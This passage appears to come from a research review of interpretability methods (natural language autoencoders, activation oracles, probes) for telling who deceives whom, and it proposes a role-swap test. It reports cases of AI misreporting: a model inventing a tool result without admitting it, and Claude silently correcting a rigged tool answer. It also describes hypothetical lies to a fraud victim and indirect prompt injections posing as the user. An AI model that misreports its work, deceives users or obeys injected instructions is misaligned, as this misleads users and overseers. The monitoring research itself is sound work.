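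Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, Qwen had to identify the historical period of a passage, the native language of an essay's author, or the age group of a blogger. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. In another test, they gave Qwen a clerical task with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of its activations included phrases like "mock license records". This is useful evidence that the model knew the records were fake, but the phrase doesn't mention anyone the model meant to fool.

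The main known fault of NLAs is that they invent details. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that claims which recurred at several tokens were more often true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. This is discouraging for a role-swapped pair, because both sentences have deception as their theme, and who deceives whom is a specific detail.

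Better training may reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this by rewarding true claims during a short final phase of training, though rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction, limited the growth of invented claims.

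### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes training on questions about hidden instructions, on yes/no questions such as whether a text is positive, and on predicting nearby text. In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reported that an oracle trained this way for Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.5% on identifying a language, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on singular or plural. It had not seen these types of question in training, and guessing would give 50%. None of these questions is about roles.

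Free-text answers are less reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from their verbalisers and found that simply rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. An oracle can also succeed by guessing the surrounding text and answering from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion.

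Relations pose a further difficulty because the question may already contain the roles. An oracle that detects only the topic of deception could answer yes to "Is the assistant deceiving the user?" A researcher would also need to ask whether the user is deceiving the assistant, and an oracle that answers yes to both questions has probably not identified who is deceiving whom.

### Whether the roles come from the activation or the verbaliser

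An NLA's verbaliser has a similar problem even when it isn't asked a question. In English, "deceives" usually needs a subject and an object. If an activation contained only the concepts "model", "user" and "deceives", a fluent verbaliser might still write that one deceives the other, probably in whichever direction was more common in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbaliser could infer more than an activation contains.

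*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might happen. The researchers trained verbaliser models to describe an SAE feature from its direction alone. When they added several directions together, the verbaliser wrote a single explanation that combined the features' meanings. A sum of directions doesn't specify how the concepts are related, so any relation in the explanation must come from the verbaliser, unless one of the features already includes it.

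The reconstruction score should in principle penalise a wrong role, but two studies suggest the penalty could be tiny. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction, although the descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well. The true share is probably higher, because the method often missed information that the activation was known to contain.

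In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) compared descriptions of an activation by how closely a reconstructor could rebuild the activation from each one. The NLA's own description gave a closer reconstruction than a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. The margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing. The next table shows how much each kind of change increased the average angle between the reconstruction and the original activation.

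| What the reconstructor read instead of the original description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| The same description with one false claim | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase that kept every claim | 1.78° |
| A description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in new words therefore damaged reconstruction more than a false one in nearly the same words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the philosophical version of this point. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first would explain how a model used Dallas to find the answer. A description can get a good reconstruction score by picking out the right activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does.

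One of Denamganaï's results is more encouraging for roles. Shuffling the words of a description did about seven times as much damage as a typical paraphrase, so the reconstructor is sensitive to word order. However, swapping "model" and "user" could do much less damage than shuffling, because it leaves a normal sentence rather than nonsense.

### A role-swap test for descriptions

No published study seems to have given an NLA role-swapped sentences and checked whether its descriptions get the roles right. In November 2026, Dawlah and colleagues listed a comparison with NLAs on Gemma-3-27B-IT as future work. Anyone could try it, since Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced free public access to an NLA for this model. At the standard limit of 120 requests an hour, describing the final token of each of Dawlah and colleagues' 2,400 sentences would take 20 hours.

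The simplest test would measure how often the descriptions name the right agent. A verbaliser that gave the same description for "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" would be right about only one of them. The NLA reads an earlier layer than the one where Dawlah and colleagues found the roles, so the researchers should also train a probe on the same activations to check whether the roles are present there. If the probe can read the roles but the descriptions get them wrong, the verbaliser is losing information.

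The second measurement would use the reconstructor. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the activations for the two sentences, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the reconstructions from the descriptions "the doctor treated the lawyer" and "the lawyer treated the doctor". If all four have length 1, the dot product measures how close two of them are. The advantage of the correct description over the reversed one is *h*₁·*r*₁ − *h*₁·*r*₂ for the first sentence and *h*₂·*r*₂ − *h*₂·*r*₁ for the second. Adding the two gives

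(*h*₁ − *h*₂)·(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

This sum is positive if swapping the roles in the description moves the reconstruction in roughly the same direction as swapping them in the sentence moves the activation. It also cancels out any general bias towards one description. Suppose the reconstructor is biased towards "the doctor treated the lawyer" because doctors usually do the treating. The reconstruction from that description might have a similarity of 0.80 to the first activation and 0.81 to the second, while the reconstruction from the swapped description has similarities of 0.78 and 0.79. The advantages are then +0.02 and −0.02, and the sum is zero.

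The test needs passive sentences too, so that the reconstructor can't succeed by matching the first noun in the description to the first noun in the sentence.

Neither outcome would be conclusive by itself. A sum near zero could mean that the reconstructor is too insensitive, as Dingeto's results suggest. A positive sum might depend on a private convention between the two halves of the NLA. Dingeto found such conventions in small artificial settings, where the reconstructor relied on false wording. Repeating the test with a separately trained reconstructor would help rule out such a convention.

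A direct test can also catch a verbaliser inventing roles. In "The doctor treated the lawyer", the activation at "doctor" can't contain the doctor's role, because the verb comes later. If the description of that activation presents the doctor as treating someone, the verbaliser supplied that role itself.

Researchers could test whether the model uses the roles by swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" in an NLA's description, reconstructing an activation from each version, steering the model with the difference, and asking it who treated whom. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have steered Claude Opus 4.6 this way. They told it to pick an odd number while its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually picked an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting difference, it picked odd numbers more often. Steering with a random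 direction had a smaller effect.

### When the transcript supplies the roles

A monitor may not need to find roles in the activations. If it reads an assistant's activations while the assistant writes to a user, the assistant is the speaker and the user is the audience. A signal for "deceive" would indicate the type of act, and the transcript would identify the participants.

Denamganaï gives a more general reason to divide the work this way. A monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can do better than one that reads the transcript alone, but only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. The transcript usually shows who is talking to whom but often not whether the speaker believes what it is saying, so activations are most useful for the second question.

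Another reason is that NLAs take a lot of compute. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Developers can instead use a probe, which takes little compute, as a first filter and send the replies it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. The filter then doesn't need to distinguish roles, as long as the second check can. Suppose that in 1,000 replies, one is deceptive and 50 honest ones discuss deception. A filter that flagged only those 51 would be useless as an alarm, but it would reduce the number of replies the second model has to read by about 95%.

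This argument is strong for an ordinary conversation between one user and one assistant, but weaker when the conversation includes a deception by someone else. In one of Anthropic's audits, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 as the result without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's descriptions referred to deception at that point. It is unclear from the transcript whether "deception" refers to the false result Claude received or to its own misleading report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the descriptions reflect Claude noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, partly because the references to deception appeared only at the answer.

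Confusion of this kind can also hide misconduct. If an assistant is advising a fraud victim, an innocent explanation is available for every deception signal, so the second check could dismiss the signal from the one reply in which the assistant lies to the victim about something the transcript can't confirm.

The number of possible assignments also grows with the number of participants. There are 2 ways to assign a deceiver and a target between a user and an assistant, but 20 among five agents in a shared conversation. Reading only one agent's activations as it writes may identify the speaker, but a message to the whole group doesn't show who the target is. The model's own representations may not show this either. For example, Bogdan and Lindsey's slots represented the "current" and "previous" characters, and with five agents the previous speaker might not be the target.

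No published study seems to have tested deception monitors on conversations between several agents. The closest evidence is about agents' actions. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that none of the models chose a wrong tool, but all of them sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target, such as emailing the wrong person called Alex. A monitor that checked only the type of action would have missed all of these errors.

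### Text that poses as the user

The transcript can also contain text written to mislead a model about who is giving it instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text in a tool's output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By this definition, being an injection is a relational property. The words "send $100 to this account" could be an attack in an email but a normal request from the user.

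Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that detect injections in six open models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Earlier probes had looked nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier with no access to the model scored 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and how far it had progressed. In the usual data, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool's output longer.

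The researchers therefore added harmless counterparts to the training data. One kind was the same moment of the same task without the injection. Another kept the attacker's formatting, a block of text made to look like it came from the user, but replaced the request with a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the formatting. The table shows how often the same type of classifier raised an alarm in applications included in its training data. The figures are medians over the six models.

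| What the agent had just read | Usual training data | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| The same content without the injection | 59% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attacker's formatting | 95% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% |
| The attacker's request in plain text | 97% | 96% |

The improved probe clearly detects more than formatting and timing. It works less well in unfamiliar applications, where it caught only 58% of the plain-text attacks, compared with 89% for the classifier trained on the usual data. The experiment also did not include a case in which the user makes the attacker's request, so the probe could be detecting suspicious requests instead of who is making them.

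A probe for who is giving instructions may not solve this, because it could repeat the model's mistake. Kale and Vishwanath cite two 2026 papers, by Ye and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, in which probes showed models representing injected text as the role it imitates. If an email is written to look like a message from the user, the model may represent it as one, and a monitor that relied on this representation would attribute the attacker's instruction to the user.

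In this case the context supplies the right answer, because the software running the agent knows which text came from a tool. The activations can still show whom the model takes the instruction to be from. A monitor that compared the actual source with the one the model assumes could raise an alarm when text from an email produces activations typical of a user's instruction, before the agent acts on it.
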